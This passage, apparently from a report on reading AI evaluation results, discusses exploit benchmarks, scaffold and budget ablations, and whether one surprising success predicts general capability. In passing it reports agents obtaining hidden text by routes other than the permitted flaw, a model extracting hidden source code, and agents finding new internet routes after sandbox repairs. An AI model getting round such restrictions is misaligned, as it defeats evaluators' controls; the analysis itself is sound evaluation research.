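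If that were right, a pass would partly reflect luck. A model that could carry out either of two attacks perfectly, but had to guess which one the judge would accept, would fail half the time despite having all the skill being tested.

But the original prompt does identify the flaw. Alexander Barry got an extract of it from the benchmark's creators and published it in *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*. According to the extract, the model's attack "must rely on the given vulnerability for a meaningful primitive", where a primitive is a building block such as the ability to read protected memory. The model may still have to guess what counts as meaningful, but it is told which flaw to use. OpenAI may have changed the prompt for its own run. Redwood Research also found that OpenAI's scorer did not check for the intended route, so a pass would have shown only that the agent had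 obtained the hidden text.

Spies's criticism is stronger when a task is impossible. Some of the supplied flaws can crash a program but can't give an attacker control of it, and the creators told Barry they think only 60 to 70 per cent of the tasks are solvable in the standard set-up. On the rest, a model can get the hidden text only by breaking the rule, so one that follows the instructions will always fail.

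Mythos Preview passed 157 of the 898 tasks, or 17 per cent, but that is 25 to 29 per cent of the tasks that were probably solvable. Impossible tasks would account for 36 to 48 per cent of its 741 failures, and those failures are not evidence that it lacked skill. In some of the other failures, it did obtain the text, but through a flaw it chose itself.

Wang and colleagues published both counts in May 2026.

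| Model | Obtained the hidden text | Used the supplied flaw | Used another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 31 per cent on the official measure but obtained only 8 per cent more of the hidden texts. Opus 4.6 was slightly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on one of these measures and did twice as well on the other.

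The judges seem accurate enough to support the distinction. On 58 runs that people had also labelled, a judge based on GPT-5.5 matched the human labels every time, and one based on Claude matched them 56 times. In both mismatches, the Claude judge marked a model as using the supplied flaw when it had used another. Only the Claude judge labelled Mythos Preview's runs, so perhaps five of that model's 157 successes used a different flaw.

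### Credit the ability that the record shows

**Observers should give a system credit for the ability visible in the record of what it did, even if that is different from the ability the benchmark's designers meant to test.**

GPT-5.5's 90 unintended solutions, which earn no credit under the benchmark's scoring, are a good test of this rule. When Wang and colleagues read such runs, they found that the agent had usually noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the supplied one. More rarely, it had decided the supplied flaw was unusable and searched the software for a new one. Finding a flaw and then exploiting it takes at least one skill the benchmark was not designed to measure, and Wang and colleagues call these solutions an important capability signal in their own right.

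Someone who wants to know what an attacker could do with GPT-5.5 should therefore start from all 210 hidden texts, while a software company that wants to know how dangerous a particular flaw is should use the 120.

The rule can also reduce the credit an agent gets. Wang and colleagues point out that agents may already know about flaws in old versions of software. An agent deserves credit for discovery if the log shows it reading the code, forming a suspicion and testing it. If it went straight to a flaw published years earlier, it has shown that it can recall and use a known weakness, which would help much less against up-to-date software.

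An unintended solution doesn't settle whether the system could have done the intended task. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model can use the supplied flaw. If models that can use it take another route in 20 per cent of runs, and models that can't use it take another route in 60 per cent, then seeing another route should lower the observer's estimate to 25 per cent. But if the other route was easier, and both kinds of model would have taken it equally often, the estimate should stay at 50 per cent.

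In the METR run where GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the hidden source code, the model showed that it could search an unfamiliar environment and recognise an answer when it found one. Those skills would be valuable to an intruder looking for secrets on a company's network, but the run provides very little evidence about whether GPT-5.6 Sol can write a program that nobody has written yet.

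## Vary the tools, scaffold and budget

A log shows how a system succeeded, but not whether it needed a particular tool or whether an older model would have done just as well with that tool. To find out, testers have to rerun the task with the same model after removing or changing one part of its setup, and with older models given the full original setup.

The runs with older models give the chance that an ordinary model would have succeeded, which observers usually have to guess. Suppose an observer again starts with a 20 per cent belief in a capability jump, and thinks a model with such a jump would succeed 60 per cent of the time. If older models succeed 20 per cent of the time, one success has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the belief to 43 per cent. But if the older models had a simpler scaffold and would succeed 45 per cent of the time with the new one, the likelihood ratio is only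 1.33 and the belief rises to 25 per cent.

### A two-by-two example

In an invented example, testers run an old and a new model on the same tasks, trying each model with a plain scaffold and a rich one.

| Success rate | Plain scaffold | Rich scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 45% |
| New model | 30% | 60% |

The developer announces that success has tripled, from 20 to 60 per cent. The rich scaffold alone accounts for 25 points of this 40-point gain, because it raises the old model from 20 to 45. The new model alone accounts for another 10, because it scores 30 with the plain scaffold. The remaining 5 come from combining the two, since the rich scaffold adds 30 points to the new model but only 25 to the old one.

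This split takes the old model with the plain scaffold as its baseline. Starting from the new system and removing one part at a time gives different numbers. Going back to the plain scaffold loses 30 points, and going back to the old model loses 15. These add up to 45, more than the whole gain, because both losses include the 5 points from the combination. Both calculations are correct. A team choosing one upgrade to the old system should use the 25 and the 10, and a team that might lose part of the new system should use the 30 and the 15.

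Some researchers avoid choosing a baseline cell by measuring from the average of all of them. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, calculate the effect of a combination as

combination = cell − model's average − scaffold's average + overall average

For the new model with the rich scaffold, this is 60 − 45 − 52.5 + 38.75, or 1.25 points. The method treats every model and scaffold evenly, but the averages depend on which ones the testers chose.

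The 5 points also depend on measuring success in percentages rather than odds. Giving the old model the rich scaffold multiplies its odds of success by 3.3, and replacing the old model with the new one on the plain scaffold multiplies the odds by 1.7. If the two effects simply multiplied, the new model with the rich scaffold would succeed 58 per cent of the time, close to the 60 per cent in the table. There is therefore little sign here that this model and this scaffold suit each other especially well.

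Measuring a combination takes far more runs than measuring a total gain. With 100 independent runs per cell, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is about 6 points for the 40-point gain and 9 points for the 5-point combination. Reducing the standard error for the combination to 2.5 points would take nearly 1,400 runs per cell.

### Removing an affordance

A clean comparison changes only one thing. For comparing scaffolds, which many researchers call harnesses, *MedicalHarness* (2026) lists what to keep fixed, including the tasks and environments, the exact version of the model, the software that serves it, the amount of text it can take in at once, the deadline and the random seeds. Because each scaffold otherwise runs as released, with its own prompts and rules for retrying and stopping, a difference in results between two scaffolds can't be traced to any one part.

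Removing affordances one at a time can mislead when one can replace another. Suppose an agent has both a search tool and a command line with internet access, and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. It succeeds 58 per cent of the time without the search tool and 57 per cent without the internet connection. Removing both would cut the rate to 10 per cent, but a tester who removed only one at a time might conclude that neither matters much. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten affordances, each present or absent, give 1,024 combinations. Testers should at least remove together those that could do the same job. Agents can find substitutes quickly, as OpenAI's did when they found new routes to the internet after its repairs in July 2026.

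In an extreme case, the scaffold accounts for nearly all of the score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark in which an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable service, removes duplicates and submits a clean set. The benchmark's scaffold retried failed downloads, removed the duplicates and put together the submission. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100, but a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

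Zhang and colleagues then made the models do these steps themselves and compared their submissions with the true records. They ran one task five times with each of seven models. With the original scaffold, all seven submitted entirely correct data. Without it, four still did so, GPT-4o averaged 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero.

Even those zeros need careful interpretation. Llama had retrieved about 83 per cent of the records on a related task where the scaffold wrote the final file, but it submitted an empty set when it had to write out all the records itself. Removing the scaffold had taken away some help and also added a tedious chore, which Llama failed to do. After removing an affordance, testers should check the logs to see what the system then failed at.

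### What the scaffold studies found

Zhang and colleagues also tested three models on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, with each of its four built-in scaffolds. Changing only the scaffold moved one model's average reward by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, and changed how the models ranked. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one scaffold and came last on another. The choice of scaffold accounted for 2.93% of the variance in results, and the choice of model for 0.80%.

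The study is too small to show that scaffolds matter more than three times as much as models, although the shares suggest it. Each combination had one attempt at each of 15 tasks, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks. With 180 results, chance would produce average shares of up to about 0.017 for four scaffolds and 0.011 for three models. Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant differences and treat the shares only as an ordering, but even the ordering is uncertain.

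One of those four scaffolds gives the model worked examples. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that the examples in τ-bench's official version of this scaffold included test tasks. They noticed the leak when they read the logs, after paying for the runs, and threw out the results. If Zhang and colleagues used the same version, leaked answers may explain part of the scaffold's apparent effect.

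The leaderboard covers nine models and nine benchmarks, with 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. On two benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues compared a scaffold built for that benchmark with a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published computational research, and in 11 of 12 on a small set of software bugs. If the scaffolds were equally good and the comparisons independent, the specialised one would do at least this well about 7 per cent of the time on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.3 per cent of the time on the software bugs. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

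A specialised scaffold contains some of its designers' knowledge of the task. A surprising success with one is good evidence of what other users of that scaffold can expect, but much weaker evidence about tasks for which nobody has built a specialised scaffold. For those tasks, the result with a general-purpose scaffold is a better guide.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a larger controlled comparison of three scaffolds, with five models and three attempts at each of 139 general-assistant questions. In the first scaffold, the model alternated between reasoning and acting in a simple loop. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third had the model write a complete plan before acting. The choice of scaffold had the largest effect for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it changed accuracy by 28 percentage points.

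The 28-point gap is probably an overestimate. It leaves out runs spoiled by a software fault, which mostly affected the two scaffolds with planning. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The simple loop also had a web browser where the others had a search tool and a text editor, so the tools may explain some of the difference. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which may have made a separate planning step more valuable than usual.

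Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from planning on the harder questions. Yao and colleagues found roughly the pattern Starace had predicted, with higher-scoring models generally varying less between scaffolds. They ran ten models with seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks, once per combination. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for a small Qwen model.

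The smaller gaps may partly reflect chance, since the best of seven scores will be higher than the worst even if all seven scaffolds are equally good. But the two studies' results differ too much for anyone to assume that a strong model's result depends little on its scaffold.

Which model looks better sometimes depends on the scaffold. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. The results include all four combinations of two of the models with two scaffolds, OpenHands and PI.

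| Tasks solved | OpenHands | PI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 60.3% |

Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 8 points with the OpenHands scaffold and trails it by 30 with PI. The drop in Claude's score is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance, although GPT-6 Astra's rise could be. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports that changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark. Nobody can therefore say how much of a gain comes from the model without naming the scaffold.

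Judging by the logs, part of the reversal seems to come from how PI handles commands that never finish. PI doesn't stop them, and 34 of its runs across two benchmarks got stuck this way. GPT-6 Astra sets its own time limit on most of the commands it runs in PI, so the missing safeguard affects it less. Someone who saw only the PI results would think GPT-6 Astra was twice as capable as Claude Opus 5, but some of that difference may come from its habit of setting time limits.

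### Separating model ability from scaffold ability

Public leaderboards contain thousands of results for different models and scaffolds, but few of them come from complete grids like these. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, fill in the gaps with item response theory, the branch of educational testing behind the earlier formula for ability and difficulty. They split an agent's ability into two parts:

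P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ*ₘ + *θ*ₛ − *β*ⱼ)))

Here *θ*ₘ is the ability of the model, *θ*ₛ is what the scaffold adds, and *β*ⱼ is the difficulty of task *j*. Adding abilities in this formula multiplies the odds, so it fits the invented example well. The formula predicts 58 per cent for the new model with the rich scaffold, compared with 60 per cent in the table.

The method can separate a model's ability from its scaffold's only if the model has also run with other scaffolds or the scaffold with other models. Otherwise, the results determine only the sum of the two abilities. Different leaderboards seldom test the same pair of model and scaffold, but they often share models or scaffolds, which lets Ge and colleagues put all the leaderboards on one scale.

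Ge and colleagues tested the formula by hiding the results of some pairings of model and scaffold, then predicting those results. The model and scaffold in each hidden pairing had both appeared in other pairings. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that the formula gave a randomly chosen success a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

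| AUC on unseen pairings | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Task's average success rate only | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Model and scaffold abilities | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Formula fitted to all results, including the hidden ones | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The predictions achieved more than three quarters of the improvement possible with this kind of formula. But the top row shows that much of their accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard, which takes no knowledge of the agent.

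The formula has no term for how well a particular model and scaffold work together. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra solved 60 per cent of the tasks with PI. As a rough check, applying the formula to the other three cells of their table gives a prediction of 24 per cent. Ge and colleagues warned that their assumption might stop holding as developers train models alongside specialised scaffolds, and it clearly fails for this pair.

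The formula also can't make predictions for a model or scaffold that has no previous results, or one whose identity the developer keeps secret. This rules out many surprising successes, which often come from unreleased models. Where the formula does apply, observers can use it to check whether their surprise is justified. If it gave a 40 per cent chance of success, they had little reason to be surprised.

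### Why more tasks do not make up for too few scaffolds

Evaluators who doubt a result often respond by adding tasks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, show why this may not help. They define the reliability of a ranking of models as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the models. In simplified notation,

reliability = *M* / (*M* + *T*/tasks + *S*/scaffolds + *R*/(tasks × scaffolds))

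*M* is the variance due to lasting differences between models. *T* is the variance from some models doing better on particular tasks, *S* is the variance from some doing better with particular scaffolds, and *R* is the remaining variance. Adding tasks shrinks the terms with *T* and *R*, but doesn't change the *S* term, which is *S* divided by the number of scaffolds.

Suppose *M* and *S* are both 1, *T* is 5 and *R* is 10, and a tester can run each model 200 times. Running 200 tasks with one scaffold gives a reliability of 0.48, and adding more tasks could never raise it above 0.50. Running 50 tasks with each of four scaffolds gives a reliability of 0.71.

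Hardy and colleagues applied their method to the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking complete systems, each a model with a fixed scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the models themselves. Adding infinitely many tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. On the web-browsing benchmark Online Mind2Web, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

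They also estimated how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks would match under two different scaffolds. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the estimates ranged from 0.151 to 0.852 across benchmarks. These estimates are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. For the benchmark with the lowest estimate, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.577. The low values mean the existing data can't rank the models well, not that the models are equally good.

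**A benchmark that is excellent for choosing which system to buy can therefore be poor for judging which model is more capable.** Someone using a leaderboard to interpret a surprising success should check how many scaffolds the leaderboard covers before taking reassurance from the number of tasks.

### Budget as an affordance

A larger budget also lets a system do things it otherwise couldn't. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests with the security company Irregular in which agents could use far more tokens than usual. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, up to the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million.

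AISI gives a hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling of the budget. If the trend continued, another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens. But the average attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost only around $10, so an attacker could easily afford a budget that many evaluators had not been using.

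AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, allows another two-by-two comparison, this time using time horizons. A time horizon here is the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a stricter standard than METR's 50 per cent.

| Time horizon on hacking tasks | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
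| Best models, from a fitted trend | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

The horizon grows 21-fold from the top left to the bottom right. The budget alone multiplies it by 6, the better model alone multiplies it by 3, and combining them contributes a further factor of about 1.2. A news report that compared the older model's usual score with the newer model's best score would attribute the whole increase to the model.

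The effect of budget varies greatly between kinds of task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, using the same scaffold and budgets, with ten attempts at each task.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
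| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, but their budgets less than doubled. The HealthBench result is more informative, because its budget grew 625-fold with almost no benefit. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Newer models generally reached higher scores and solved harder tasks at large budgets, so a test with a small budget can understate their advantage over older ones.

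McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and counted a task as solved if any answer was right. In half of the attempts, they told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, being able to resubmit added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. A scientist with an unsolved problem usually has no one to check each answer, so the lower figure is closer to what they should expect. Even that may be too high, because they would have to pick the right answer out of several.

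A larger budget doesn't always improve results. Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher reasoning-effort setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Li and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench with different scaffolds. It solved 60 per cent of the tasks with the PI scaffold, at $4.66 per task, and 52 per cent with another scaffold, at $19.94 per task.

Budget is the easiest of the three to vary, because one long run shows what would have happened with any smaller limit. If an agent found the answer after 30 million tokens, the same run would have failed with a limit of 10 million. This assumes that the agent was not pacing its work to fit a limit it had been given. Testers who record the token count at each success can plot the score against the budget without running anything again. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is a lower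 bound on what the model can do.

### When a rerun is impossible

After an incident, outsiders usually can't repeat the test. The developer may not have released the model, the environment may belong to a company that has since repaired it, and the logs may be private.

If outsiders can access the environment but not the model, they can still run older public models there to see how much of the success comes from the environment.

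Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers change the weights behind a model's name without notice. Testers should therefore repeat the original set-up alongside the altered one, rather than compare a new run with an old score.

If the original environment no longer exists, testers can build a simulation of it, as Anthropic and UK AISI did after their own incidents. A simulation works well for testing known affordances, but it will leave out any flaw its builders don't know about. An agent that fails in the simulation might therefore still have succeeded in the original.

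Sometimes only the logs are left. Kirgis and colleagues point out that reading logs costs far less than doing new runs. But it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw, because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider may each have added instructions. An agent that used a tool may not have needed it, but it probably did if the log shows that it first tried several other approaches and failed.

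When everything is closed, observers should make a narrower claim. Under the rules that Zhang and colleagues propose, a benchmark with a sound scorer but an uncontrolled scaffold supports conclusions only about the model and scaffold together. Observers can also estimate the probability of a jump as a range. In the example at the start of this section, someone confident that older models' true success rate with the new scaffold was between 20 and 45 per cent could put the probability of a jump between 25 and 43 per cent, with the higher success rate giving the lower probability.

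It would be most useful to ask the developer for the missing number, the older model's success rate with the new model's scaffold, tools and budget. The developer usually has both the old model and the new set-up, so it can measure this rate without revealing how either works. If the older model did badly, the developer would have good reason to publish the result, because it would make the new model look better. Not publishing it is therefore weak evidence that the older model did rather well.

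## Ask how far success at one task predicts success at others

Reruns show how well a system does the same task with different help, but forecasters usually care about other tasks too. Someone who hears that a model has broken into a company's network may wonder whether it could also run a research project. People regularly make this kind of inference about each other, often with good reason.

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a single general factor, *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the research since then and reports that one factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's test scores, and that *g* scores from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement.

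People also learn skills in a fairly predictable order. Someone who can solve differential equations can nearly always do long division, because schools teach division first and the harder skill builds on it. An employer can therefore infer a lot about a stranger from one difficult feat. AI systems learn differently, so neither regularity has to hold for them.

### The case for a general factor

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto made an early attempt to test this for language models. They proposed that performance on complicated tasks depends on a few underlying capabilities, such as language understanding, reasoning and code generation, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into those capabilities. They extracted the capabilities from standard benchmark scores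 with principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models, and used them to predict performance on more complex tasks.

Later studies found that a single factor accounts for most of the variation in models' scores. Krakauer analysed 19 models that had scores on each of five benchmarks, and cites a much larger study by Ilić and Gignac. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models.

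| | Number tested | Tests | Variation that one factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, typical result | Many studies | Varies | 40–60% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 90% |

The research organisation Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as its rank on another coding test would.

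Epoch AI uses this agreement to justify its Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks into one number per model. The index uses the educational-testing formula described earlier, treating each benchmark as a single test item. Epoch estimates each model's capability, each benchmark's difficulty and how sharply each benchmark's scores rise with capability, using only the scores and not release dates or training compute. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent.

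Epoch can compare models that haven't taken all the same tests. If one model has scores on benchmarks A and B, and another has scores on B and C, their scores on B link them. This lets Epoch compare new models with old ones tested on benchmarks that have become too easy to be useful.

The index also provides a simple check on a surprising score. Epoch gives the expected scores on two equally difficult benchmarks, ARC-AGI (puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks).

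| Model's index | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |

Suppose a model's other results put its general capability at 140, but it scores 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. If those results understated its capability and it is really 150, the model should score about 59 per cent on WeirdML. If 140 is right and something peculiar to ARC-AGI raised its score there, it should score about 39 per cent on WeirdML.

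The index assumes that capability has only one dimension, so it is not evidence that this is true. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes its method as the simplest statistical framework possible. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains of benchmark scores after removing the general factor, and names it after Anthropic's Claude models. The index's median correlation with its component benchmarks is 0.90, but the lowest is 0.46.

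### Why one odd success may not carry over

Benchmark scores correlate partly because newer models do better than older ones on almost any test. Shoe size and reading ability correlate among children for a similar reason: both increase with age, though neither causes the other. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of model release dates tend to show higher correlations. Its data for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025.

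By Krakauer's figures, release date accounts for 47 per cent of the variation in scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and 72 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science. These shared trends over time would alone produce a correlation of about 0.58 (the square root of 0.47 × 0.72) between the two scores.

After Krakauer removed the trend over time from all five benchmarks, the general factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. The trend therefore explains only part of the factor. Models that do better than others of the same age on one benchmark still tend to do better on the rest.

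Krakauer also argues that the factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, its share was 92 per cent among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64 per cent among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Four models are far too few to establish a decline, as he accepts.

He also found that, with the general factor removed, the average correlation between benchmarks was −0.24. Specialisation isn't needed to explain this. All five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so removing it leaves each model above its own average on some tests and below it on others, which forces the average correlation to be roughly −0.25. But advanced science still correlated positively with competition mathematics, as did school mathematics with short programming exercises, and the tests in each pair may share a narrower skill.

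Model size may also account for much of the general factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed results from a large public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor was mostly a proxy for each model's parameter count. Kearns built an alternative statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. It predicted results on held-out benchmarks better than Ruan and colleagues' method did.

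The general factor may still be real, since larger models may be better at most things. But a surprising success doesn't change a model's size, and an observer who knows the model's size and release date already has much of the information the factor could provide.

**A correlation across models is weak evidence that one model's unexpected success will carry over to other tasks.** The correlation describes what usually happens, and an unexpected success is a departure from it. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose all benchmarks have the same spread of scores, every pair has the same correlation *r*, and they share nothing except a general factor. If an observer already knows a model's scores on *n* benchmarks, and it then beats expectations on another, the observer's prediction for any further benchmark should change by

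change in prediction = surprise × *r* / (1 + *nr*)

If we treat Epoch's 0.73 as an ordinary correlation, a model that scores 10 points above expectation on its first benchmark should have its predicted score on the next one raised by 7.3 points. If the model already had four earlier results, the same surprise should raise the prediction by 1.9 points, and if it had ten, by 0.9. The earlier results already give a fairly good estimate of the model's general level, so most of the surprise probably comes from something specific to the new benchmark. A single task is a much noisier measure than a whole benchmark, so a surprising result on one should change the prediction even less.

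The formula would understate the effect if a model had learned something new that several tasks need. Whether this is likely depends on why scores correlate. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy, and if models had something like it, more of it would improve performance on every task. Krakauer contrasts this with the view of Spearman's contemporary Godfrey Thomson, who thought that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities. If Thomson's account fits AI systems better, a new skill will help only with tasks that use it. For example, a model that has learned to search unfamiliar software for flaws should get better at finding ordinary bugs, but not at judging whether a legal argument is sound.

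### Uneven abilities

Success rates can vary widely even between tasks in the same field. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs for problems, but 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. The odds of success were about 11 times as high for monitoring.

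News coverage generalized too far from the lower figure. The headline of Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, says that agents "stumble on core software engineering", a much broader category than code for serving models. Researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, and the tasks behind the two figures may have differed in length and difficulty.

A gap this large is compatible with a general factor. In Epoch's formula, a single level of capability can produce a 79 per cent score on one benchmark and 25 per cent on another if the second is harder. A general factor means that a model which beats its rivals at monitoring training runs will probably beat them at writing serving code too, though it may still write serving code badly.

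To predict how well an AI system will do at a second task, a forecaster has to know how hard that task is for AI systems, and human experience can be a poor guide to that. An engineer who can write serving code could probably learn to watch a training run in an afternoon, so people expect AI systems to acquire the skills in that order. Older models' results on the second task are a better guide than intuition about which task is harder.

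One explanation for the unevenness is that success is easier to check at some tasks than at others. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to improve models at coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The method is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

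*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of this gap. The researchers gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power for each. The agents completed all the engineering without help. They also proposed approaches much like those of the papers' authors, but tested them on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up. The papers' authors graded the results as they would conference submissions, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

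Some of the failures would be strange in a person who could do the engineering. Both agents finished with more than half of their usage budget unused, although they could see the balance and were encouraged to use it. They also gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours of a six-day project.

The study can't establish a general failure rate because it covered only two papers, and its graders had answered the same questions themselves and knew that an AI had written the submissions. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has since released more capable models. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's scaffold, Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures probably weren't caused by a single weak model or scaffold.

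METR found a similar contrast in its latest tests of public models, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. For example, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

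These weaknesses may not be permanent, since earlier ones shrank quickly. OpenAI estimated that the share of tasks its agents completed rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The odds of success rose nearly threefold for the shorter tasks and by a factor of about 3.6 for the longer ones, so agents improved at least as fast where they had been weaker. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so better models may not account for the whole increase. The figures also group tasks by length, and long tasks are not always open-ended.

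The gap between strong and weak areas can also grow while the weak areas improve. If success at checkable tasks rose from 40 to 80 per cent while success at open-ended tasks rose from 10 to 25 per cent, the second rate would have more than doubled, but the gap would have grown from 30 to 55 percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. A forecaster can expect models to get better at open-ended work without treating a spectacular success at a checkable task, such as the Navier–Stokes proof, as a sign that they already have.

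### Skill, learning and competence

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created ARC-AGI, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a benchmark score measures skill at a task, which is different from intelligence. As Krakauer summarises it, developers with enough training data can make a system skilled at a task without it gaining any general ability to reason. Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it had.

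Suppose two models each solve 80 per cent of some kind of puzzle, but one practised on a million similar puzzles and the other saw only ten examples. They are equally useful to a customer who needs those puzzles solved, but the second is much more likely to do well on a kind of puzzle that neither has seen. News reports of a surprising success usually describe the model's skill without mentioning how much it practised.

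The difference may not matter for common work, for which there is plenty of training data. If developers can train a model on nearly everything, a system with a million separately acquired skills could do most jobs, however inefficiently it learned them. That is less likely to work for rare events and new research questions, where there has been little to practise on.

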